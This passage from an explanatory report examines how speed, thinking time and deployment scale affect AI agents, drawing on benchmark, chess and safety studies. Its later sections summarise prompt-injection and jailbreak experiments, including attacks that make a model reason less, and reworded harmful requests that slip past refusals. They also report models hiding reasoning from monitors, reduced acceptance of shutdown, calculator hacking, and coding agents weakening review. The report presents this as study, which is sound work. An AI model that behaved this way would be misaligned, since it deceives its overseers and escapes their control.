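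The researchers then raised the reasoning effort from low to high. With the clock paused, all six models did better. Claude Opus 5 went from 62% to 70%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 42% to 58%. But with the token clock at 64 tokens a second, the higher effort cut Claude's score from 44% to 30%, while Kimi-K3 improved from 24% to 36%. At some speed above 64 tokens a second, then, high effort would start to help Claude instead of hurting it. The experiment can't locate that speed precisely, since Claude's scores changed by seven tasks with the clock running and four with it paused.

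Experiments timed by the wall clock gave similar results. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 18% of the tasks at low effort and 11% at high effort. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning mentioned the ten-second limit for a move, but the model kept rechecking the coordinates. It ran out of time because its first decision took 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds.

Tang and colleagues had an AI judge pick the main cause of each failure under the wall clock. Of the 2,326 failures with a clear cause, 19% came from reasoning for too long, and another 21% were unfinished attempts, some of them due to slow service. Faster hardware would mainly help with these two groups. The rest included clicks in the wrong place, misread instructions and faulty logic, which are mistakes a fast model can also make.

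The models with a fixed amount of reasoning almost never failed by thinking too long, which accounted for 0.7% of their failures. More often, they misjudged whether to act or wait. This accounted for 26% of their failures, compared with 9.5% for models at high effort. The judge was a language model, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

### A strong slow model against a weaker fast one

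Pan and colleagues published a benchmark with almost the same name, RealtimeBench. In *The World Won't Wait*, they compared two models on six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a *decision model* that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing out its reasoning, took about half a second. Both received a text description of the game. The previous action continued until a new one arrived, so if Mario was running toward an enemy, he kept running.

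GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused than when they were running, and far better overall. The averages below are on a scale where 100 means reaching a fixed target in each game.

| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Normal speed | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times faster | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| 2 times faster | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol responded so late that doubling the speed of the games did not change its average. Running the model twice as fast in a double-speed game would therefore not have raised its average. It would have needed hardware about 36 times faster to respond as quickly as Jev.

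Jev benefited much more from small changes in speed, although it doesn't use extra time to reason. Its average roughly doubled between the fastest games and the normal ones, and doubled again when the games paused. The reactive agent in the experiment by Wen and colleagues gained nothing from speed because it always had time to finish. Delay hurt Jev's play, so a speed-up helps it much as it helped the single rule r3 in the theoretical example. Pan and colleagues show the effect of a short delay in a game of Snake. Turning left was safe when the agent chose it, but the response took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667. The snake had already moved down a row when it turned, and it hit a deadly object two steps later.

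The effect also depends on how the program controls its environment. In Bird, where the player flaps through gaps between pipes, Jev scored about 7 both with the game paused and at normal speed. It chose a schedule of flaps at a time, and the schedule continued while it worked on the next one. The researchers suggest this is why the scores were similar, but they didn't test it separately.

Pan and colleagues then used the slow model to improve the fast one. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused copies of the game and wrote short instructions, for example to release Mario's jump button before jumping again. During play, Jev followed the instructions without help from GPT-6.1-sol. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six kinds of game. The instructions also raised the averages of three other models, though one model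 got worse at two games.

Jev's weights hadn't changed, and it still answered without long reasoning. The quality of a program's decisions can therefore change even when its thought per decision is capped, if somebody else does the thinking in advance and gives it the results. Pan and colleagues point out that the method could also pass on harmful instructions, which a fast program may apply repeatedly before a person can intervene.

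### Training a model to use the clock

All these models had learned mainly from tasks where nothing changes until the model answers. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and Frogger, in which a frog has to cross lanes of traffic. Both games kept running while the model reasoned. They started slowly, at 1,600 tokens per step, and gradually sped up. The model also received each new game state while reasoning, so it could change its decision before acting.

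The researchers compared it with a version that trained while the game waited, and with another whose reasoning they cut off at the end of each step. They tested all three on a new task, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back, and sorted the failures by whether the agent was hit because it was still thinking or made a wrong move.

| Training | Tokens per step | Won | Too late | Wrong move |
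|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 400 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Game waits | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reasoning cut off | 400 | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reasoning cut off | 50 | 24.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| Game keeps running | 400 | 94.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Game keeps running | 50 | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The version that trained while the game waited never made a wrong move and failed only by acting too late. An eightfold speed-up raised its success rate from 0% to 49%. The version with a cutoff always acted in time, but at the faster pace three quarters of its games ended in a wrong move. Its cutoff changed with the pace of the game, and training on the running game ended at the target pace. The lower rows therefore show how well each training method works at a given pace, and only the top two rows show how a speed-up affects an unchanged program.

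At 50 tokens per step, the model trained in running games won more often than the ordinary model did with eight times as much time. Most of the gain came from training with the clock running. In Snake at 50 tokens per step, that change alone raised the average reward from 0.02 to 0.55 on the kinds of task the model had practiced. Also showing the model new states while it reasoned raised the reward to 0.60, and gradually speeding up the game raised it to 0.85. On a kind of task the model hadn't practiced, the final reward was only 0.60.

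Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in simple games whose clock counted tokens, so larger models may benefit less. If the method carries over, developers could make AI agents much better at fast-moving tasks without waiting for faster chips, a gain that forecasts based only on hardware speed would leave out.

### Where extra speed stops helping

Some environments change slowly enough that a program can think with almost no added delay. Conversation is one of them, because people speak much more slowly than a language model writes. *Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a voice assistant that starts reasoning while the user is still talking. In one example, the user mentions the weather in Denver early in a long, rambling question. The assistant looks up the forecast and starts to answer three seconds before the user finishes.

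On spoken math problems, a small, fast model finished its thinking before the question ended 88% of the time, while a larger, slower one did so 52% of the time. Faster hardware would help the larger model catch up, but finishing even sooner brings little benefit once the thinking fits into the time the person takes to speak. After that, a designer could use further speed for more deliberation without making the user wait.

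In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models play the fighting game Street Fighter. They found that a model gained nothing from responding in less than about 200 milliseconds, because the game could process only about five actions a second. The fastest model they listed took 142 milliseconds and lost to slower models that chose better moves.

Whether people or AI agents do better also depends on the task. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people to try their benchmark. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best AI agent 32%. People acted about once every 0.9 seconds, while the agents took 3 to 11 seconds per action. On the web tasks, people succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra at high effort. The researchers attribute this to the agents knowing more and interpreting long instructions quickly. An agent that is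 far too slow for a video game may therefore already be fast enough to beat most people to tickets or bargains online.

### Success and harm

Nearly all these experiments measure how often a program achieves its goal, so their scores, like the designer's utility function in the theory, leave out harm to other people. They also count most failures equally, even though a wrong action can do more damage than a missed one. In one of the web tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol closed bookings for two cancelled cruises, but a later update reopened bookings for one of them. The model didn't respond to the change, so customers could book a cruise that wouldn't sail. The benchmark counts this as one failed task, the same as when the model is too slow to buy a ticket.

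Frogger has a similar limitation, because the frog dies whether it moves too late or jumps in front of a car. The version that trained while the game waited failed only by being late. In the payment example, an operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong payments might therefore prefer it to the version with the cutoff, even where the cutoff version succeeds more often.

Kang and colleagues measured losses, which few studies have done. They had language models trade Nvidia and Amazon shares in a simulation that used real prices from one day in August 2024. Each model started with $10,000, and faster orders got better prices. The researchers made models faster by storing their numbers less precisely. The model sizes below are in billions of weights.

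| Model size | Precision | Time per decision | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 bits | 1.30 seconds | +17.2% |
| 14 | 8 bits | 0.80 seconds | +23.1% |
| 14 | Mix of 8 and 4 bits | 0.71 seconds | +26.5% |
| 7 | 16 bits | 0.62 seconds | −3.3% |
| 7 | 8 bits | 0.39 seconds | −12.9% |
| 7 | Mix of 8 and 4 bits | 0.39 seconds | −7.3% |

As the models got faster, the better one earned more and the worse one lost more. Kang and colleagues conclude that faster responses don't help when the decisions are poor and can increase the rate of loss.

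The experiment doesn't establish this, though it is plausible. Lower precision may have changed the smaller model's decisions as well as its speed. Its two faster versions took almost the same time, yet one lost far more than the other, so speed can't fully explain the losses. A faster order also got a better price, which should have made each bad trade slightly less costly. The larger losses must therefore have come from more trades or worse ones, and the published results don't show which. A cleaner test would run the same 7-billion-weight model at full precision, vary only the delay before its orders reach the exchange, and count its losing trades.

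## Experiments that give a program longer to think

A trading program given the same prices makes a different choice on a faster machine only if it does more computation before each order. Researchers can test the effect of extra computation without a faster machine by giving the same program more time per decision and comparing its choices. They have done this for decades with chess programs and more recently with language models.

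### Chess engines on faster computers

A conventional chess engine searches possible continuations until its time for the move runs out. Doubling its thinking time has nearly the same effect as doubling the speed of its processor, because either change lets it examine twice as many positions. Hippke (2021) relied on this in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, in which Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016, played matches against copies of itself that had half as much time.

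Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. The table shows Stockfish's rating at intervals of two doublings.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain from four times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | – |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 536 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 363 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 228 |
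| 1.1 million | 3205 | 175 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 63 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 34 |

An engine with four times the computation should score about 96% against its slower copy at the slow end and about 55% at the fast end.

The results for single doublings are noisier. Some matches had only 100 games, so chance can easily shift the estimate by 20 points. But a similar test of another engine, Houdini 3, also found shrinking gains. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 positions per move added 237 points, while going from two million to four million added 79.

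Stockfish's returns shrank faster than the simple theory of search predicts. In that theory, returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling adds the same number of points. Stockfish may have fallen short of this because strong engines make few mistakes that a deeper search could exploit. Ken Thompson, who built the early chess machine Belle, also described returns flattening. A reader of Hippke's post suspected that early testers had mistaken slow, steady growth for a plateau.

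An engine's design also matters a lot. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that a 1994 home computer running Stockfish 8 could have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. In a later test, Hippke used measurements of Stockfish's own speed on old processors and moved the date to 1997. The engines people actually had on home computers reached that level only around 2006.

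Hippke then ran the opposite test, with an old engine on a new computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home computers became about eight times faster over those years. Eight times the computation raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points, but it needed about 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13.

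Hippke concluded that faster hardware explains 30–50% of the progress in computer chess over the period, which is probably too high. On equal hardware, the gap between the two engines was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. The 189-point gain from faster hardware comes on top of that gap, so its share of the total is 33% (189 of 568 points) or 23% (189 of 820). The games also lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected similar results in longer games but didn't test them.

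### A chess network that doesn't search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess program built at Google DeepMind. The program is a neural network with 270 million weights that estimates the chance of winning after each legal move. It plays the move with the highest estimate and examines no further continuations, so extra thinking time makes no difference to it.

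The network learned from Stockfish 16, which spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves. This would have taken a single processor about 24 years. Much of the computation behind the network's moves therefore happened before its first game. On the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

A faster chip would let the network choose the same move sooner. That could keep it from losing on time, since it is slow compared with chess engines, but it couldn't correct a bad choice. For example, when several moves look certain to win, the network may switch between winning plans and never complete one. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by having Stockfish choose the move in such positions, which changed the program.

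They also compared two earlier networks with and without search. AlphaZero's network had a rating of 1992 when it only judged the position after each move, and 2470 when the program could simulate 400 continuations. With the same change, the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open project, rose from 2418 to 2858. At these rating differences, the version with search would be expected to score about 93% against the version without it. A faster machine could produce a similar gain if the program used the extra speed to simulate more continuations.

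How a program divides its thinking time can matter as much as the total time. Stockfish's rating was 2711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and 2935 when it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which is about the same total time. In the second case, it could spend most of the time on the promising moves.

Networks without search have improved since then. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a network that finds the only drawing move in a difficult defensive position and repeats Nigel Short's famous long king march. According to Ruoss and colleagues, versions of this network about the size of their own network play better and need less computation. So a program can play moves that look like the result of long-term planning even when its thought per move is strictly capped.

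### Training in place of thinking

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-type programs, which combine a neural network with search, and tested some of them with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

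With a fixed network, playing strength rose slowly at first as the search grew, then quickly, and then leveled off. Jones also found that a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. At that rate, a program that needed a tree of 225 positions would play equally well with no search beyond the current position if it were trained with a hundred times as much computation.

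The exchange looks surprisingly good for search, since training happens once and search happens at every move. Jones argues that this is because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position.

Whether extra training or extra search uses less computing overall depends on how much the program gets used. If a developer has already used an amount of computing T on training, increasing the training tenfold takes another 9T and saves fourteen fifteenths of all later search. This reduces the total if search over the program's lifetime would otherwise have taken more than about 9.6T.

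*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. It estimates that training takes 6ND operations and answering takes 2Nk, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts at each question. A larger model therefore needs more computation for both. When the computation for answering is included, the best choice is usually a smaller model trained on an unusually large amount of data, which leaves more computation for repeated attempts.

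Because more training can make up for less thinking, a cap on thinking offers only a limited safety guarantee. The developer of a payment model capped at 2,000 tokens can still release a better-trained version that makes stronger choices within the same limit.

### How much language models gain from longer thinking

Language models also tend to do better when they think for longer. All six models in Realtime-Bench did better with more thinking when the clock was paused. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that larger thinking budgets improved several models' performance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

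A rough calculation shows why these gains may stop. In one type of logic puzzle, the solver works out facts such as who lives in which house by filling in a grid one deduction at a time. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that a model needs about 100 tokens to write out each deduction. At that rate, a five-by-five grid takes about 2,500 tokens and an eight-by-eight grid about 6,400, if the model never backtracks. A model given far fewer tokens has to skip steps or do them without writing them down, while one given far more can use the extra tokens only to check its work or explore alternatives.

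Some tasks need far less thought. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) measured how accuracy changed with reasoning length in a language model that works with audio. Before special training, longer reasoning made accuracy collapse. After ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, accuracy fluctuated with no clear benefit from length. When the model was also rewarded for the quality of its reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with length, up to 76.5%. With an added penalty for overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens.

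The same extra tokens therefore worsened the performance of one version of this model and improved that of another. A faster machine gives a program more time to think, but the program may need different training to use that time well.

*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) concludes that the gains from thinking at the time of use follow no universal law like the one for training. Models can use the extra computation in very different ways, and the benefit depends on how hard the task is and how accurate any feedback is. An operator who buys a faster chip can't assume that generating ten times more tokens will improve results on one task as much as it did on another.

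### Tasks where more thinking makes answers worse

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning would lead to mistakes. They tested nine models in two ways. In the first, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, from none up to 16,384 tokens in some cases. In the second, they set no amount, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

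One set of tasks hides a trivial question among irrelevant details. The prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some statistics or computer code, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, was almost always right when it didn't reason. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. Its reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractions.

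OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions but had a different weakness. Some questions resembled the birthday paradox, a well-known puzzle about how likely it is that two people in a room share a birthday, but only asked how many rooms there were. Models recognized the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant details raised o3's accuracy because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

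In a more realistic task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing it 16 example students with their actual grades largely prevented this shift.

The sharpest drop was in DeepSeek R1, whose accuracy on the fruit questions with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers. This drop appeared when R1 chose how long to think, but not when the researchers asked it for more reasoning on the same task. A model may write more because it is already confused, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. The decline in Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that extra thought can do harm, since it also appeared when the researchers set the budget.

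Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose mistakes, so they are not typical. The same models stayed accurate with long reasoning on ordinary arithmetic tests. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different weaknesses. Still, the experiments refute the idea that more deliberation is always safer. A model that handles payments could plausibly have the same trouble with an invoice that includes pages of irrelevant notes.

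Gema and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning changes how models answer questions about being switched off. In one multiple-choice test, the model is given a scenario in which its developers have built a better assistant and want to unplug the current one. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71–72% for R1. On the other safety questions, most models showed little or no clear change.

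With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to give a practical answer, such as that replacing a worse system makes sense. It wrote more about a reluctance to be shut down when it had a large reasoning budget, though it often doubted whether the feeling was real. These are answers to a questionnaire, so they are weak evidence of what the model would do if it could prevent a shutdown. They show that the result of a safety test at one reasoning budget may not hold at another. Faster hardware would change Sonnet 4's answers only if the operator used the extra speed to raise the budget.

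### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Two models with the same error rate can make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two payment models each check the same ten forged invoices many times and wrongly approve them 10% of the time. The first always approves the same one invoice and blocks the other nine. The second approves each invoice one time in ten.

Hägele and colleagues separate these cases with a standard formula from statistics:

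error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one try to the next. Their measure of *incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. If a model approves a forged invoice with probability q, the average squared error is q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q). Over the ten invoices, the first model's error adds up to 1 and its variance to 0, so its incoherence is 0%. The second model's error also adds up to 1, but its variance adds up to 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so its incoherence is 90%.

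A forger who discovers which invoice the first model accepts can send it repeatedly, and running the model faster gets each copy paid sooner. With the second model, any forged invoice needs about ten tries on average to be accepted, and faster hardware shortens the time those tries take.

To see how thinking affects the two kinds of mistakes, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Because those questions also tended to be harder, the researchers then split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half was still considerably more incoherent.

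Requesting more reasoning, by contrast, improved performance on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think that a larger budget helps models go back and correct their mistakes. When a model reasons at length without being asked to, that may be a sign that it is lost, as with DeepSeek R1 and the fruit questions. The result for requested budgets is more relevant to an operator with a faster machine, and it is mildly encouraging.

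Hägele and colleagues expect future failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited, because nearly all their tests had a clear right answer that matched what developers wanted. They note that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent mistakes could dominate as models improve. In that case, more deliberation might make a program better at pursuing the wrong goal.

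### Thinking time and resistance to attack

Attackers try to trick language models into breaking their rules, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more thinking protects two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against such attacks. They let the models reason for longer without training them against the attacks.

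In one experiment, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker could write anything there and tried to make the model answer 42, or give the right answer plus one. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length the success rate fell toward zero as the model thought for longer. Sometimes the rate rose at first, apparently because a model needs some thought to follow the attacker's instructions. Thinking also stopped most attacks in which a web page contained an instruction to output a certain word.

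Longer thought helped much less when the rules were open to interpretation. An automated attacker had up to 25 tries to obtain information that could help with a crime. It often removed the harmful intent from its request and asked for the same facts for general education. Longer thought did little to stop this tactic, since answering the reworded question might not break any rule.

Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful attacks at the other levels, the attacks worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

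Needing twice as many attempts is a modest barrier if each attempt takes little computing power. An attacker whose program runs ten times faster can make ten times as many attempts in the same period. If each attempt had the average chance of success from this experiment, that attacker would still succeed about five times as often against the highest level as a slow attacker would against the lowest. More deliberation can therefore make each of the defender's decisions safer while faster hardware for the attacker raises the number of successful attacks.

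Attackers can also make a model reason less, which leaves it easier to fool. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that does this, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A defender could watch for unusually short reasoning, but a successful attack still gives the attacker some control over how much the program deliberates, even on very fast hardware.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested twelve openly available models and confirmed part of OpenAI's result. They varied how long the models thought, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by forcing them to stop or continue. With longer thinking, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored more hidden instructions, rising from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate at keeping a secret key rose from about 60% to 80%. As in OpenAI's experiments, longer thinking made little difference to whether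 models refused harmful requests.

The benefit reversed when the researchers counted what the models wrote in their reasoning as well as their answers. OpenAI's experiments had assumed that attackers can't see the reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that some models show it, and that every extra token is another chance to write something harmful or reveal a secret. The risk builds up over tokens just as the chance of at least one bad payment builds up over decisions. If the risk is at least 0.01% for each token, the total risk is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

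In the experiments, the share of cases in which the reasoning of a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 stayed free of hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. How much harm this does depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key is lost as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but an instruction that the model repeats without following may do no damage. Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because many newer models use tools while they reason. Such a model could send an e-mail before it reaches a better conclusion.

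Later work partly explains why the gains vary so much. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra thinking adds the most protection to models that already resist attacks fairly well, and that even light training on examples of attacks makes the extra thinking more useful. A poorly protected model may therefore gain little from a faster machine, even if the operator uses all the added speed to let it think longer.

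### Thinking that doesn't appear in the token count

All these experiments with language models measure thought by the number of tokens, but a model also computes while it produces each token. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues writes no reasoning, yet it solved 95% of a set of chess puzzles, most of which it couldn't have memorized. The researchers also trained smaller versions, all with the same number of weights but with different numbers of layers, which run one after another. A network with two layers solved 55% of the puzzles, and one with sixteen solved 81%. The trend isn't perfectly regular, since a network with four layers did worse than the one with two, but it suggests that the extra layers do part of what a search would otherwise do.

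Language models are getting better at this kind of unwritten reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked without writing out any steps and solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

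The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models would leave content out without being told to. But written reasoning that is short or looks harmless may now omit more of the thinking behind a decision.

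Token counts are still a reasonable way to compare runs of the same model. A model does about two operations per weight for each token, so one with 8 billion weights does roughly 32 trillion operations in 2,000 tokens, whether the chip is slow or fast. A model with 70 billion weights does about 280 trillion. An operator who replaces the payment model with a larger or better-trained one and keeps the cap of 2,000 tokens may therefore allow much more thought about each invoice, even though the logged token count stays the same.

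## Running the same policy many times

An operator can also use a faster machine, or more copies of the program, to make more decisions with the same amount of thought per decision. Each decision is no worse than before, but failures that were too rare to matter may start to happen regularly.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

As in the payment example, the chance of at least one failure in N independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that a single decision fails. The expected number of failures is Np. With p at one in a million, the figures are:

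| Decisions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of failures and the probability of at least one are nearly equal while failures are unlikely, but they diverge as failures become likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats them as equal in an example with a million queries a day. The expected number in that example is one failure a day, but about 37% of days would pass without one.

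At 90 decisions an hour, the payment model takes about 15 months of continuous work to make a million decisions. A machine ten times faster, or ten copies at the old speed, would take 46 days. Over the full 15 months, either would make ten million decisions if enough payments arrived. If only 90 payments arrive an hour, the fast machine is idle nine tenths of the time, and the chance of a failure over 15 months stays at 63%.

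In practice the operator doesn't know p. A model with a failure rate of 3/N has about a 5% chance of passing N tests without a failure. A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 3,000 failures in ten million decisions.

### Forecasting failures that tests don't reach

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduced a way to predict such failures from a small test. A model that answers with some randomness might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. The researchers call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behavior its *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by repeating the query many times, or by computing the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer.

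Queries differ greatly in this probability. A larger deployment therefore does more than repeat the same small risk, because it also brings in more unusual queries, and the worst of them gets worse. Jones and colleagues found that the worst case tends to grow in a regular way. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k depend on the model and the behavior. Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and that each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros. The worst query in 1,000 then has a probability of one in 10,000. In 10,000 queries the worst reaches one in 100, and in 100,000 it reaches one in ten. A test of 100 queries would almost certainly find nothing wrong with this model.

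The researchers make each forecast by fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extending it. They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting the worst case among 90,000 queries from 900. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The average error across all settings was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

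Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment of up to 500,000 queries would contain a particular harmful instruction. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the instruction, because small probabilities add up over many queries. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. The researchers expect the same trend to hold for the billions of queries that commercial models answer, but checking this would be too expensive. The method also assumes that people send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals would violate that assumption.

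Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make such answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of an answer. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly.

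The researchers also found that innocent changes in wording can greatly affect the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite each harmful question 25 times. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the worst rewrite raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have missed this risk.

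In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely rare behavior is from a model's answers alone, so their method also works on commercial models. They split a rare event into steps that are less rare. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those a very long one, and one in ten of those an extreme one, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extreme answer, but the tester only has to measure one-in-ten chances. They used this method to estimate how often twelve models generate far too much text, in some cases with as few as 200 trials. However, they generated the prompts artificially and warn that the results don't show how often the problem occurs in real use.

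### Failure rates in real use

OpenAI has measured some of these rates directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased model write the next response in real ChatGPT conversations and counted the misbehavior. After the release, they measured the same behavior in actual use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 63 of every 100,000 responses and disallowed extremist content in about 5. At that rate for extremist content, a billion responses would include roughly 50,000 violations.

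The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

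Sample size is a harder limit. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing is 9.5%, and a single case might escape notice. For GPT-5.4, the researchers designed their audit of about 700,000 real responses to detect new kinds of misbehavior that occurred at least three times in 100,000. An operator making a billion decisions would want to know about failures thousands of times rarer than those.

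A failure rate also depends on where people use the model. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions with AI programming agents for the research organization Transluce. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission. None of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions did. The agents, tasks and users may all have differed, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. Still, multiplying a failure rate from one workplace by the number of decisions in another could give a misleading estimate.

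Most failures of programming agents are also fairly minor. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the developer spent extra effort and lost trust in the agent, but there was no irreversible damage. The study could not count failures that developers never noticed or fixed without comment.

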